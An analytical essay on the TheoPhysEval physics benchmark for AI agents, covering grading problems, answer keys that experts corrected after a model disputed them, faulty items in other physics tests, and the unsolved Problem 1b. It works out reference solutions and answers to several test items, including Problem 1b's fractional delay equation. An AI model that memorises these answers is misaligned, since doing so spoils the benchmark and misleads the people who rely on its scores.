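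If guessing had helped much, the weaker agents should have done better on these five short-answer problems than on the rest. TheoPhysEval reports a grade for every agent on every problem. The three weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each attempted every problem twice, once with web search and once without. Together they passed 16 of 30 attempts on the five problems (53%) and 148 of 270 on the others (55%), so there is no sign that guessing helped. However, the five problems may be harder than average, and lucky guesses may have made up the difference.

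Luck may also have affected the grades on short-answer problems. Across all five agents, the result changed between the two attempts in 8 of 25 cases (32%) on these problems, compared with 33 of 225 (15%) on the others. Web access could explain some of these changes, and the numbers are small.

With web search, Astra passed all five short-answer problems, so leaving them out would change its score from 49 out of 50 to 44 out of 45.

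### Conventions the questions left open

A numerical answer is easy to check only if the question fully determines it. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found two problems that allowed more than one answer.

In Problem 9a, the solver uses a formula from string theory to derive a new series for π, then reports how far the sum of the first ten terms is from π. The question gives no value for N, a whole number in the formula that sets how many correction terms to include. Agents chose 1 or 2, and the answer key accepts either. The question as printed in the paper also leaves some doubt about whether the 4 at the start of the original series counts as one of its ten terms.

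Problem 11d is about wormholes, tunnels connecting distant regions of space. Two of the three numbers in the answer are lengths in an abstract space of field values. Physicists can define distance in that space in more than one way. For example, doubling all squared distances makes every length √2 times larger without changing the physics. The question doesn't specify which definition to use, or how to measure the charge that the third number depends on. Here too, the answer key allows for the choices that agents made in the runs.

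Settling such points after seeing the answers is risky, because a generous marker could excuse almost any wrong number as an unusual convention. But a convention has to be used consistently. In the wormhole problem, for example, a different definition of distance multiplies both lengths by the same factor, so their ratio should stay the same. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, applied a similar rule to a question involving a derivative that could be taken with respect to either N or log N. The graders accepted both, as long as the answer stated which one it used and kept to it.

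Few points depended on these decisions. Only Astra passed 9a, and only Astra and Opus 5.5 passed 11d. Counting both problems as failures would leave Astra with 47 out of 50, still ahead of Opus with 45. The automatic check is a bigger concern for people who rerun the test, because it could fail a correct answer from an agent that chose N = 3. Chandra and colleagues recommend checking such answers by hand.

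Mistakes like these are common in tests of AI agents. *Harbor-Index* picked 82 tasks from 6,627 candidates in existing tests and found that a task no leading agent can solve is often broken, for example because its instructions don't match its grading program. No agent solved Problem 1b in TheoPhysEval, which is a reason to look at it closely. The physicists planned to mark it by eye because more than one equation can fit the curve it shows.

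The team's use of AI agents to compare numbers is a minor worry, because the code is simple and other people can inspect it. Searching for ambiguous questions took more judgement, and the authors don't say which agent did it. An agent reviewing its own answers might not notice that it had picked one of several options. The authors warn that other ambiguities may remain.

### What a final answer leaves out

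Final-answer grading doesn't assess how an agent reached its result, though many of the questions call for more than a number. Problem 2c, on the lowest point of a rescaled random walk, calls for an analytical proof, but the grade depends on three coefficients. Some of the same answers might have lost marks under the rules of *PHYRD*, where a correct formula isn't enough if the question also calls for a derivation.

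Yeadon and colleagues measured how often a solution with a correct final answer contains an error. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models of early 2026 wrote for physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists and language models looked for errors, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error.

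Most of these errors were harmless. In eight solutions, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it.

Both of those questions could be answered correctly by luck. In one, the model had to say whether a property of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. It reasoned about the wrong property and answered "down", which was correct because the right property also goes down. In the other, the model had to count how many energy-like values lie below 14. It wrongly assumed that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct. Asking for the values to two decimal places would have exposed the mistake.

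Most answers in TheoPhysEval are precise numbers that a faulty argument would rarely produce, so a correct answer is good evidence that the argument behind it was largely sound. The evidence is weaker for the short-answer problems. The calculations are also longer than those in typical exam questions, which leaves more room for errors that don't change the final answer but that a physicist would want to know about before building on the work.

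Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, Astra often gets the intermediate physics right as well as the final answer. They didn't measure how often. They recommend that readers who want a full solution get one from a model that solved the problem.

Another option is to have a language model check the reasoning. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) uses one to judge whether a final answer follows from the derivation shown, whether or not the answer is correct. This would catch an agent that wrote down a result without support, but not a consistent derivation that starts from a false assumption.

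Judges are also weakest at spotting faulty solutions that end in the right answer, which final-answer grading misses. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the correct answers, the models found many more of the faulty solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that they found more of those that ended in the right one.

In First Proof, a mathematics challenge that also uses unpublished research problems, mathematicians instead read and judge the whole proof. There is often no alternative in mathematics, because the statement to be proved is known from the start and only the argument is left to assess. Human graders can also recognise an unexpected method or a small gap that is easy to repair, but they are slow and may disagree.

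Doing the same for TheoPhysEval would have required specialists in eleven areas of physics to read up to 500 derivations, because five agents each attempted the 50 problems twice. At an hour per derivation, that would be about twelve weeks of full-time work, and many would surely take longer.

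## How experts' answers were corrected after the models disagreed

Several answers in the final key differ from the ones the contributors first supplied. According to the post by Raju that Tabarrok quotes, Astra's score was "in the late eighties" when the organisers first marked its answers, with Opus 5.5 close behind. Kagan-Kans writes that the organisers then gave Astra the experts' written solutions and asked it to find its mistakes. According to Astra's response, the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

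The organisers went back to the contributors, who in several cases found what Raju calls "subtle errors buried deep inside their calculations". Astra's score rose to 98% as the contributors revised their answers. Chandra and colleagues report that Astra's answer was correct in all of these cases.

TheoPhysEval doesn't report how many answers changed. Astra's score at the first marking corresponds to 43 or 44 correct answers out of 50 (86% or 88%), and it finished on 49, so the experts probably revised five or six answers. This assumes that the first marking covered all 50 problems and that only revised answers raised the score. Accepting more than one convention on two questions (9a and 11d) might account for a point or two of the increase.

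The paper doesn't identify the revised problems or describe the errors. Karch, who supplied one of the wrong answers, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and that it has comments on nearly every paper he sends.

If five or six answers in the answer key were wrong, a solver who made no mistakes would have scored only 44 or 45 on the first marking. Astra was within a point of that limit, and the point it missed was for Problem 1b, which no agent solved. The revision therefore changed Astra's apparent failure rate from about one problem in eight to one in 50.

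Opus also benefited from the corrections. It was behind Astra at the first marking and finished on 46, so it must have gained at least three points.

### The case for reopening disputed answers

Most of the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. If an expert and an agent work separately and get the same number to several digits, both are probably right, because separate mistakes are unlikely to produce the same number. If their numbers differ, at least one has made a mistake or read the question differently. Organisers with limited expert time should therefore use it on the problems where the answers differ.

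Suppose experts get 12% of the problems wrong, Astra gets 2% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. Both would then be wrong on 0.12 × 0.02 = 0.24% of the problems, or about a tenth of a problem in a set of 50. The error would go unnoticed only if both reached the same wrong number. Agreement is weaker evidence for short answers such as the tetraquark count (8b), because two faulty calculations could easily give the same small whole number.

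Checking a proposed correction is also much easier than finding an error unaided. Suppose the expert who worked out the Page time of the black string (10d) had left the exponent in the area formula at 3, its value in five dimensions, when four dimensions require 2. Finding that mistake in pages of algebra and code might take hours. Once someone points to the exponent, the expert can count the dimensions and check it in a minute, without having to trust the model.

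Astra's objections are also more informative because of how the organisers worded their question. They asked Astra where it had gone wrong, which implied that the expert was right. Yeadon and colleagues found that models report far fewer errors when the prompt presents a wrong answer as correct. A model with that tendency would have been more likely to invent a mistake in its own work than to dispute the expert's.

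The published grades provide a partial check on the revised answers. Opus matched the final key in at least one of its two attempts on 48 of the 50 problems, all except 1b and the series for π (9a), so at most one revised answer lacks support from another company's model. This is weaker evidence than a second physicist's calculation, because Opus was probably trained on many of the same papers as Astra. Still, the agreement makes it unlikely that several experts accepted errors that only Astra made.

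### What a one-sided review can miss

The procedure was still lopsided. The organisers reopened answers because a model disagreed with them, so checking Astra's apparent failures could raise its score but not lower it.

How much this matters depends on how many errors remain among the 43 or 44 problems on which Astra and the expert agreed from the start. They would rarely reach the same wrong answer by chance when it is a long decimal number, but they could if they relied on the same source or if the expert had help from AI, as some contributors did.

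If a formula in a contributor's published paper has a wrong sign, the contributor may carry the error into the altered problem, and an agent that starts from the same paper may do the same. Their wrong answers then match, and the agent passes. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the literature, so turning off web search wouldn't reliably expose the error. Karch's experience with his old papers suggests this worry is realistic, although a comment from Astra may not be about an error that changes a result.

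Models sometimes borrow a formula without checking that it applies. In the re-grading study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one question four times, and in three of the attempts it took an extra minus sign from a published paper. The sign was correct for the related quantity calculated in the paper, but not for the one in the question. The error was visible because the reference answer had the right sign. If the question's writer had made the same mistake, the grader would have accepted the model's answer.

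Another weakness is that the experts probably knew Astra's objections when they rechecked their work, though neither Raju's post nor the paper says whether they did. An expert who already has a specific correction may check the step it concerns and stop as soon as the two answers agree.

This may be less serious than it sounds. If correcting one sign makes the expert's number match Astra's to six digits, the match is good evidence that the rest of the calculation is right too. The match is much weaker evidence if the expert replaced a long section of the calculation with Astra's version, because the two results then come partly from the same calculation.

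The paper doesn't mention a second specialist who solved the disputed problems independently. Outsiders would find it hard to check the answers because the authors published only final answers, not full solutions. The authors recommend getting the full solutions from a model, which could mean using Astra to check its own answers.

A list of each original answer, its error and the revised answer would have helped a lot. It might have embarrassed a few contributors, but it would have let other physicists judge the corrections for themselves.

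### What blind re-solving would add

The organisers could check the answers better by giving the disputed problems to specialists who had seen neither the expert's answer nor the model's. They could mix in some undisputed problems so that the specialists wouldn't know which ones were disputed. They would also have to ask the specialists to work without AI and to derive the main formulas themselves, because a specialist who copied the formulas from the same paper as the expert could repeat any error in it.

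If the specialists reached the revised answers, readers could rule out that the experts had merely been swayed by Astra's answers. If a specialist reached the original answer or a third one, the problem would need more work.

The authors estimate about a day per problem, so this would take at least 12 days for six disputed and six undisputed problems. It would probably take longer, since the contributors themselves know these calculations best.

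However, re-solving six undisputed problems would provide little information about the rest. Even if all six answers held up, the error rate among the undisputed answers could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. Specialists would have to re-solve all 44 without finding an error to lower that limit to about 7%. Blind re-solving therefore makes most sense for the disputed problems.

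Checks that take less work could cover some of the others. For a problem adapted from a paper, the contributor can run the new program with the original values and see whether it reproduces the published result. This would catch mistakes made while adapting the calculation, but not mistakes in the paper itself.

### Faulty questions and answers in other physics tests

Like other physics tests, TheoPhysEval has had wrong answers in its key. Ansari and colleagues examined failures in six other tests and found that most were not due to errors by the model. Their team came mainly from Yale University and included members of the trading firm Jump Trading. Faculty members and graduate researchers checked questions in their own fields.

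Three of the tests consist mainly of exercises, from undergraduate to olympiad level and beyond. Experts wrote the questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (the theory of solids and liquids), and CritPt (research-level problems from many areas of physics).

| Test | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or reference answer | Right answer rejected by the grader | Model wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before and after |
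|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

The third column adds up to 194 faulty items. The faults include wrong reference answers, missing assumptions, contradictory conditions and ambiguous wording, and the study doesn't give a separate total for wrong answers. In one CritPt question, for example, the solver has to calculate the energy of a set of interacting spins, but the question doesn't specify which of two common definitions of spin to use. The two definitions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

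One of the wrong answers in HLE-Physics is easy to check. An observer sees four stars, and the apparent angle between every pair is the same. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° to each other, and star 3 at 135° to both. The question asks for the ratio

(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄)

as the second observer sees it.

Going from one observer to the other multiplies each quantity 1 − cos θ by one factor for each of the two stars involved. The products (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) and (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) each contain all four stars once, so both change by the same amount. They are equal for the first observer, because all the angles are the same, and must therefore be equal for the second. The ratio is then

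(1 − cos 90°) / (1 − cos 135°) = 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586

The reference solution had the right algebraic expression but an arithmetic error in its last line. Sol answered 2 − √2, and the grader marked it wrong.

TheoPhysEval seems to have had a smaller share of faulty items than the other expert-written tests. Five or six of its answers were revised and two of its questions left conventions open, so seven or eight of its 50 items, or about 15%, were faulty if none of these overlap. The reviewers found faults in 60% of the questions in CMT-Benchmark and 38% of those they checked in CritPt. The true share for TheoPhysEval may be higher, though, because nobody systematically rechecked the answers on which Astra and the expert agreed.

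The re-grading study has some of the same weaknesses as the TheoPhysEval revision. On the first four tests in the table, the reviewers looked only at rejected answers, and they saw Sol's response and a preliminary AI-written review before giving a verdict. The team then removed the faulty questions.

On HLE-Physics, that removal can account for the whole improvement. Sol first scored 47.3% on 202 questions, which is about 95 correct answers. Dividing 95 by the 116 questions that remained gives 82%, slightly above its actual score on them. The new score therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewers were right to remove the other 86.

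Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected questions on these four tests, and they chose different labels for 56. For most of those, they agreed that the model wasn't to blame and differed only over whether the question or the grader was. On 22 questions, or 11% of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. A third reviewer settled each dispute.

The results for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt are more convincing because specialists reviewed every question in the chosen set, whether or not the model had answered it correctly. The team asked the specialists to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution.

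CritPt's official solutions are not public, so the reviewers had to solve the problems themselves before comparing their answers with Sol's. Sol matched their answers in 82.6% of its attempts even with the original wording, compared with 32.3% on the public leaderboard. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the leaderboard covers all 70 problems and its testers ran the model separately. The reviewers could also use AI tools, so the test wasn't truly blind. Still, it shows that reviewers can arrive at a large correction in a model's favour without starting from the model's objections, which makes the TheoPhysEval revisions easier to believe.

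In *Is Physics Dead?*, an essay about the Yale study, Sous (2026), who helped lead it, notes that Astra scored no better than 32% on the uncorrected CritPt. A few weeks later it scored 98% on TheoPhysEval, whose authors consider their problems more advanced on average. CritPt's original grading probably accounts for much of the difference, though some may come from the web access and other tools that Astra had on TheoPhysEval.

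### Whether the AI tested the experts

Tabarrok found the revised answers the most remarkable part of TheoPhysEval. The experts' answers were supposed to be the "ground truth", meaning the answers that testers treat as correct, but Tabarrok wrote that in the end "the AI answers were ground truth for testing the experts". In China, Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article about whether physicists will be the next to follow mathematicians, also singled out the wrong reference answers and concluded that the people who set the problems had become the ceiling. That is a fair description of the first marking, when a perfect solver could not have scored more than about 90%.

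The organisers asked the contributors about the disputed answers, and an answer changed only after its contributor had found the error. Tabarrok's description therefore goes a little too far, because the organisers didn't treat Astra's answers as ground truth. Its objections were more like those of a good referee, who can show an author where a calculation fails. The experts' original answers stood on most of the problems, and on three of those Astra gave a wrong answer or none when it ran without web search.

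But he is right that the exercise ended up measuring the experts too. Their first answers matched the final answer key on 44 or 45 of the 50 problems, while Astra's matched it on 49.

The comparison between the contributors and the models isn't fair, and it is hard to say which side it favours. The contributors had often done a similar calculation before and could take as long as they liked. But they may have checked a test problem less carefully than a result they were about to publish, and none of them knew that anyone would compare their accuracy with a model's.

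Fifty problems are also too few to measure the error rate precisely. Five or six errors could come from a true rate between about 3% and 24%. Even a rate of about 3% would justify Karch's new habit, because Astra costs so little to run.

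## The one problem GPT-6-Astra missed

Problem 1b, which no agent solved, shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it, meaning an equation that relates a quantity to its own rate of change. The equation has to meet four conditions:

- It is autonomous.
- It contains no derivative of order greater than 1.
- It has at most five terms.
- Its coefficients are round numbers between −1000 and 1000.

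In an autonomous equation, the rule for change doesn't depend on time. Coffee cooling in a room at a steady temperature follows such a rule, because its rate of cooling depends on how hot it is, not on when someone poured it. If f′ is the rate of change of f and t is time, then f′ = −2f is autonomous and f′ = −2tf is not. A derivative of order 2 is the rate of change of a rate of change, such as acceleration.

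The question doesn't say what the curve represents. The prompt told agents to answer 0 if no suitable equation existed.

### Forward and inverse problems

In a forward problem, the solver knows the law and works out what follows from it. In the microbe problem (2a), for example, the solver starts with the growth equation and answers a question about the resulting population. Problem 1b is an inverse problem, in which the solver starts with the result and has to find the law.

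Inverse problems are often harder because different laws can produce the same result. The curve e^(−2t) satisfies f′(t) = −2f(t), which ties the rate of change to the present value. It also satisfies f′(t) ≈ −0.271 f(t − 1), which ties the rate of change to the value one unit of time earlier. Nobody could tell from the curve alone which law produced it.

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that whoever made the curve had an advantage over the agents. They could pick an equation and have a computer draw its solution in minutes. An agent sees only the drawing and has to search through all the equations that could have produced it. Even an equation with just four unknown whole-number coefficients allows about 16 trillion combinations.

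The main difficulty, though, is guessing which terms the equation contains. Once a solver knows them, a standard fitting method can estimate the coefficients almost instantly. The reference solution to 1b uses two kinds of terms that most people wouldn't think of when asked for a differential equation.

### The reference solution

The equation in the paper is

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

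It applies from t = 0 onwards. The starting data are f = −11/10 for the unit of time before t = 0 and f(0) = 1.0073 × 10⁻⁵.

D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, and f(t − 1) is a delay term. The equation has exactly five terms, counting f′, and its coefficients are all round numbers in the permitted range. None of its derivatives has an order greater than 1. In hindsight, that condition looks like a hint, since asking for a first-order equation would have been more natural.

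### Fractional derivatives

Differentiating t³ once gives 3t², and differentiating again gives 6t. A general formula gives the result of differentiating n times, and it still makes sense when n isn't a whole number. Applying it with n = 1/2 to the function t gives about 1.13√t. Applying it once more gives 1, the ordinary derivative of t, so taking two half-derivatives is the same as differentiating once.

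For functions that aren't simple powers, the reference solution uses the Riemann–Liouville definition:

D^α f(t) = [1/Γ(1 − α)] · d/dt ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)^(−α) f(s) ds

Here α is the order, between 0 and 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The integral adds up the values of f since time 0, giving more weight to recent ones. The formula then takes the ordinary rate of change of that weighted total.

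Unlike an ordinary derivative, which depends only on the values of f close to the current time, a fractional derivative depends on all the values of f since t = 0. This makes it useful for modelling materials and fluids whose behaviour depends on their past.

Ordinary and fractional derivatives differ even for a constant. The ordinary derivative of 1 is zero, but its derivative of order 1/3 is 0.74 t^(−1/3), which falls over time, from 0.74 at t = 1 to 0.37 at t = 8.

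Another common definition of the fractional derivative, the Caputo derivative, gives zero for a constant. The choice of definition matters a good deal in Problem 1b, as the next stage of the calculation shows.

### Delay terms

Wang's *Numerical Solvers for Delay Differential Equations* describes a delay differential equation as one in which the derivative at a given time depends on the function's values at earlier times. Such equations come up in biology, economics and automatic control. A thermostat that reacts to the temperature a minute ago is a simple example, and the delay can make it overshoot.

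A delay equation needs more starting data than an ordinary one. In 1b, finding f′ at t = 0.3 requires the value of f at t = −0.7, so a single value at t = 0 isn't enough. MathWorks' *Solving nonlinear fractional delay differential equations (FDDEs) with one constant delay*, a program for a related family of equations, requires users to supply a function covering the period before the start.

In the reference solution, that function is the constant −11/10. The plotted curve begins at t = 0, so a solver has to infer the earlier values from their effect on the later ones.

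### How the equation makes the curve

The usual way to solve an equation with a constant delay is the method of steps, which works through one delay at a time. The values before t = 0 determine the curve from 0 to 1, that stretch determines the curve from 1 to 2, and so on. *Delay Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations* (Polyanian, Sorokin and Zhurov, 2024) introduces the method in its opening chapter.

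Between t = 0 and t = 1, f(t − 1) is always −1.1. The delay term and the constant therefore cancel:

500 × (−1.1) + 550 = 0

Only the fractional derivatives are left:

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t)

The term with the factor −5 outweighs the other, so f falls. It loses about 5% of its value in the first thousandth of a unit of time, then falls more and more slowly. By t = 1 it has fallen to about a ninth of its starting value.

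Under the Caputo definition, both fractional derivatives of a constant would be zero, so f would stay at its starting value until t = 1. A solver who found every coefficient but used this definition would get a flat line where the reference solution falls. This would be an easy mistake to make, because the MathWorks program uses Caputo derivatives.

After t = 1, the delay term, 500 f(t − 1), starts to use values from the curve itself. Those values are so small that the term is at most about 0.005 until t = 2 and no longer cancels the 550, so the slope jumps from almost zero to 550. The fractional derivatives slow the rise, so f reaches only about 130 at t = 2 instead of about 550.

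From then on, the delay term multiplies these larger values by 500, and the growth becomes explosive. Solving the reference equation gives roughly these values:

| t | f(t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 130 |
| 3 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 900,000 |
| 5 | more than 50 million |

### Why an ordinary equation doesn't fit

The most natural reading of the question is that the answer should be an equation of the form f′ = g(f), where g depends only on the current value of f. No such equation can produce a curve that falls and then rises, or rises and then falls.

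The reference curve passes through the height 5 × 10⁻⁶ twice, falling shortly after the start and climbing steeply just after t = 1. In an equation of the form f′ = g(f), the slope depends only on the height, so g(5 × 10⁻⁶) would have to be both negative and about 550, which is impossible.

The question rules out the two standard ways physicists make a curve turn round. One is to let the rule depend on time, as in f′ = cos t, and the other is to include a second derivative, as in the equation for a swinging pendulum.

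An autonomous equation with no derivative above the first can have a solution that rises and falls if it fixes only the square of the slope, because the slope can then have either sign at a given height. For example, sin t solves (f′)² = 1 − f². But the slope of sin t passes smoothly through zero at each turn, while the slope of the reference curve jumps at t = 1. No function with a derivative at every point can have such a jump, so an equation of this kind could match the curve only approximately.

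If "differential equation" has its ordinary meaning, no equation matches the reference curve exactly, so 0 is a defensible answer even though it is wrong according to the answer key.

### Clues in the curve

A solver who did suspect delay and fractional terms could have learned a lot from the shape of the curve. The sudden change of slope at t = 1 points to a delay of 1, because that is when the equation stops using values from before the start. The slope just after t = 1 gives the constant, 550. The growth after t = 2 depends mainly on the coefficient of the delay term, so it gives that coefficient, 500. For the constant and the delay term to cancel before t = 1, the value before the start must be −550/500 = −1.1.

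The order of the fractional derivative, 1/3, also affects the start of the curve. An ordinary exponential decay starts as nearly a straight line, so its first drop is proportional to t. Here the first drop is proportional to t^(2/3), where the exponent is 1 minus the order. A solver would need accurate readings from the very start of the curve to see this.

The term D^(1/5) f is much harder to identify, because the other coefficients can make up for its absence. For example, this equation leaves it out and changes the −5 to −4:

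f′(t) = −4 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

With the same starting data, its solution stays within about 15% of the reference solution up to t = 5, while the curve ranges over more than 13 powers of ten. It has one term fewer than the reference, and a marker might well have accepted it.

Several equations fit the curve, so numerical conversion wouldn't work for this problem. Chandra and colleagues would have accepted any equation whose solution visually matched the curve well. This generous standard means the agents didn't fail merely because they missed one particular set of numbers.

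### Whether the question was fair

Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution "plays upon the phrase 'differential equation'" and that, strictly speaking, the problem might seem unfair. They kept it because physicists often have to work out an underlying process from imprecise data, and sometimes have to drop an initial assumption.

The reference solution also uses the word "autonomous" loosely. In an autonomous equation, the starting time shouldn't matter, but a fractional derivative measured from t = 0 depends on how much time has passed since then. For example, the derivative of order 1/3 of a constant is half as large at t = 8 as at t = 1. Measuring from t = 7 instead would give a different result at t = 8.

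The variable t doesn't appear on its own in the equation, which depends on time only through the definition of D. A version of the fractional derivative that covers the whole past, with no starting time, would remove that dependence. But the solution given in the paper starts at 0, and the first part of that solution depends on that choice. An agent that took "autonomous" seriously would have had a good reason to reject fractional derivatives of this kind.

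Terms like these do appear in published research. *Fractional Time-Delayed differential equations* (2025), a cosmology paper, studies equations that combine fractional derivatives with delays. It also derives an equation for the universe's expansion rate, in which viscosity depends on the expansion rate at an earlier time.

Similar effects appear in the three problems that follow 1b. In the vortex problem (1c), the force on each particle depends on its past motion and acts like a derivative of order 1/2. In Problems 1d and 1e, on modified electromagnetism, charged particles respond to fields from a slightly earlier time. All three are forward problems, in which the solver is given the physics, and Astra solved them with web search. It could evidently work with memory and delay when the problem description included them.

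The comparison with real research is only partly convincing. A physicist with a puzzling curve usually knows what produced it. If it came from a polymer or a feedback circuit, memory or delay would be obvious things to try. The physicist could also repeat the experiment with different starting conditions, or find out what happened before t = 0. An agent working on 1b had one curve with no physical context, and a prompt that allowed 0 as a fallback answer.

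Researchers have to question the terms of a problem, and a good one might have asked whether "differential equation" had to mean an ordinary one. But researchers can explain to colleagues why they relaxed an assumption, while an agent that breaks a rule in a test question risks being marked wrong. The prompt gave no sign that this rule was flexible.

On balance, the question seems unfair as worded, and it somewhat resembles the ambiguous questions that Ansari and colleagues found in other physics tests. One more sentence saying that fractional and delay terms were allowed would have removed most of the unfairness. The question would still have been a hard inverse problem, and a failure would have been easier to interpret.

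### What the agents did

At list prices, the ten attempts at 1b cost about $44 in total.

| Agent | Cost with web search | Cost without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | $0.42 | $0.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $16.72 | $15.99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $2.27 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.39 | $0.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | $2.13 | $4.06 |

With web search, Astra wrote about 3,000 tokens on 1b, the fewest for any of the 50 problems, although the organisers had set it to its maximum reasoning effort. Its average was about 18,000 per problem. It wrote about as much on the thermostat problem (3a), which takes a few lines of algebra, as it did on 1b. Without web search, it wrote about 5,000 tokens on 1b.

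Chandra and colleagues don't report Astra's answer, so it may have returned 0 or proposed an equation that didn't fit. Such a short attempt would be consistent with Astra quickly deciding that no equation existed. It wrongly dismissed two other problems as impossible when it had no web search, so it could have made the same mistake here. But a short attempt could also have ended in a poor guess.

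Giving up early can't explain all the failures, since DeepSeek and Opus both worked on the problem at length without finding an equation that fitted. With web search, DeepSeek processed about 5 million tokens, some 60 times as many as Astra, and wrote 275,000 of those itself. Its attempt was cheap only because DeepSeek's prices are low. Opus's attempt cost about 40 times as much as Astra's, making 1b its second most expensive problem, after the magnesium–boron crystal (6d).

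Astra's most informative attempt took place in a private chat outside the test. Astra guessed that the equation would need both fractional derivatives and delay terms, which is the step that requires the most imagination, but it did not search thoroughly enough to find the right parameters.

This suggests that Astra was capable of producing the idea but failed in its search for it. But the evidence is weak because the paper doesn't include the conversation. If the user said that the ordinary methods had failed, or that the question contained a trick, the idea would have been much easier to guess.

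Rerunning the problem with a prompt that explicitly allows fractional and delay terms could separate the two difficulties, because any remaining failures would come from the search for parameters or from misreading the curve. Several runs with the original prompt would show how often Astra tries such terms without being told they are allowed. Each run costs about 50 cents, so both experiments would be cheap, though longer searches would cost more.

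## What a score of 49 out of 50 says about doing physics

Chandra and colleagues say the best AI agents can accurately carry out concrete calculations across theoretical physics. They think some models may already calculate better than the best human researchers, but they say current agents cannot do physics research alone.

The evidence for accuracy is strong, but only for the leading agents. With web search, Astra solved 49 problems and Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without it, they solved 46 each. A single run of 50 problems leaves room for luck, but the lower end of Astra's 95% confidence interval is still about 89%. By comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems with web search, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21.

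The comparison with human experts has less evidence behind it, because no physicists sat the test. Huxiu reports one direct comparison from outside the test. As a doctoral student, the Turkish physicist Emre Onur Kahya spent a year on a quantum gravity calculation that filled about 500 pages. In October he wrote that in ten hours Opus 5.5 had redone the calculation, produced a paper and the code, and found mistakes in his original. None of the mistakes changed his conclusion. This is impressive, but it is one calculation that Kahya picked himself, and Opus may have known the published result.

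TheoPhysEval can't show whether agents could do research alone, because physicists chose and stated all 50 problems. The argument that they couldn't is based on the work required before a calculation and on agents' results on problems nobody had solved.

### Two earlier tests with lower scores

Other tests of research-level physics have produced much lower scores. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes one that more than 50 physicists at 30 institutions built from their own research. CritPt has 71 challenges, each meant to resemble a small research project. The physicists also split the challenges into 190 shorter tasks to see which steps a model could manage.

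CritPt is designed much like TheoPhysEval. Its problems are unpublished, and contributors often made them by altering a published result. Other problems apply a known method to a new system or require an intermediate step that a paper skipped. The answers are numbers, formulas or short Python programs, which the graders run on test cases. Contributors avoided quantities that are often 0, 1/2 or π, since a model could guess those. When they couldn't avoid a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if the model got them all right.

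CritPt's coverage differs somewhat from TheoPhysEval's. Condensed matter physics accounts for 25 of its challenges, more than any other field, and others are in atomic and nuclear physics, which have no theme of their own in TheoPhysEval. Some of the challenges involve designing or interpreting an experiment.

By November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best model on CritPt, averaging 5.7% on the challenges without tools and 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. By September 2026, Sous noted, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Astra had scored above about 32%.

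*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* has 57 problems at five levels of difficulty, from easy undergraduate exercises to research. Only 11 are at the top level, and each corresponds to one difficult step in a publishable paper. TPBench leaves out any step for which a person would need a calculator, whereas many TheoPhysEval problems require long numerical programs.

TPBench shows how quickly models were improving. GPT-4o, from May 2024, could solve almost nothing beyond undergraduate level. OpenAI's o3-mini, released eight months later, solved about half of the advanced graduate problems and a few of the research ones. The original results stop there, and no TPBench scores for Astra seem to have been published.

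### Why TheoPhysEval's scores are higher

Chandra and colleagues believe TheoPhysEval's problems are harder than CritPt's. If so, scores on TheoPhysEval should have been lower, but they weren't, and the researchers don't claim to know why.

Much of the improvement since 2025 comes from better models, but that can't explain why the same model, Astra, scored 98% on one test and about 32% on the other.

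Tools could account for some of that gap. On CritPt, running code and searching the web raised GPT-5's score by only seven percentage points, though that more than doubled it. On TheoPhysEval, Astra solved three fewer problems without web search. Nobody tested it without the ability to run code, but its score would surely have been much lower, because an agent can't simulate the flow over a flat plate (1a) by writing out its reasoning.

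Faulty questions and reference answers in CritPt are a better explanation. After experts corrected them, Sol's average score rose to 87.5%. Ansari and colleagues also report that Sol solved 51 of the 54 remaining challenges (94.4%) in at least one of four attempts. With corrected scores, the gap is about ten points, which a newer model with web search could easily make up.

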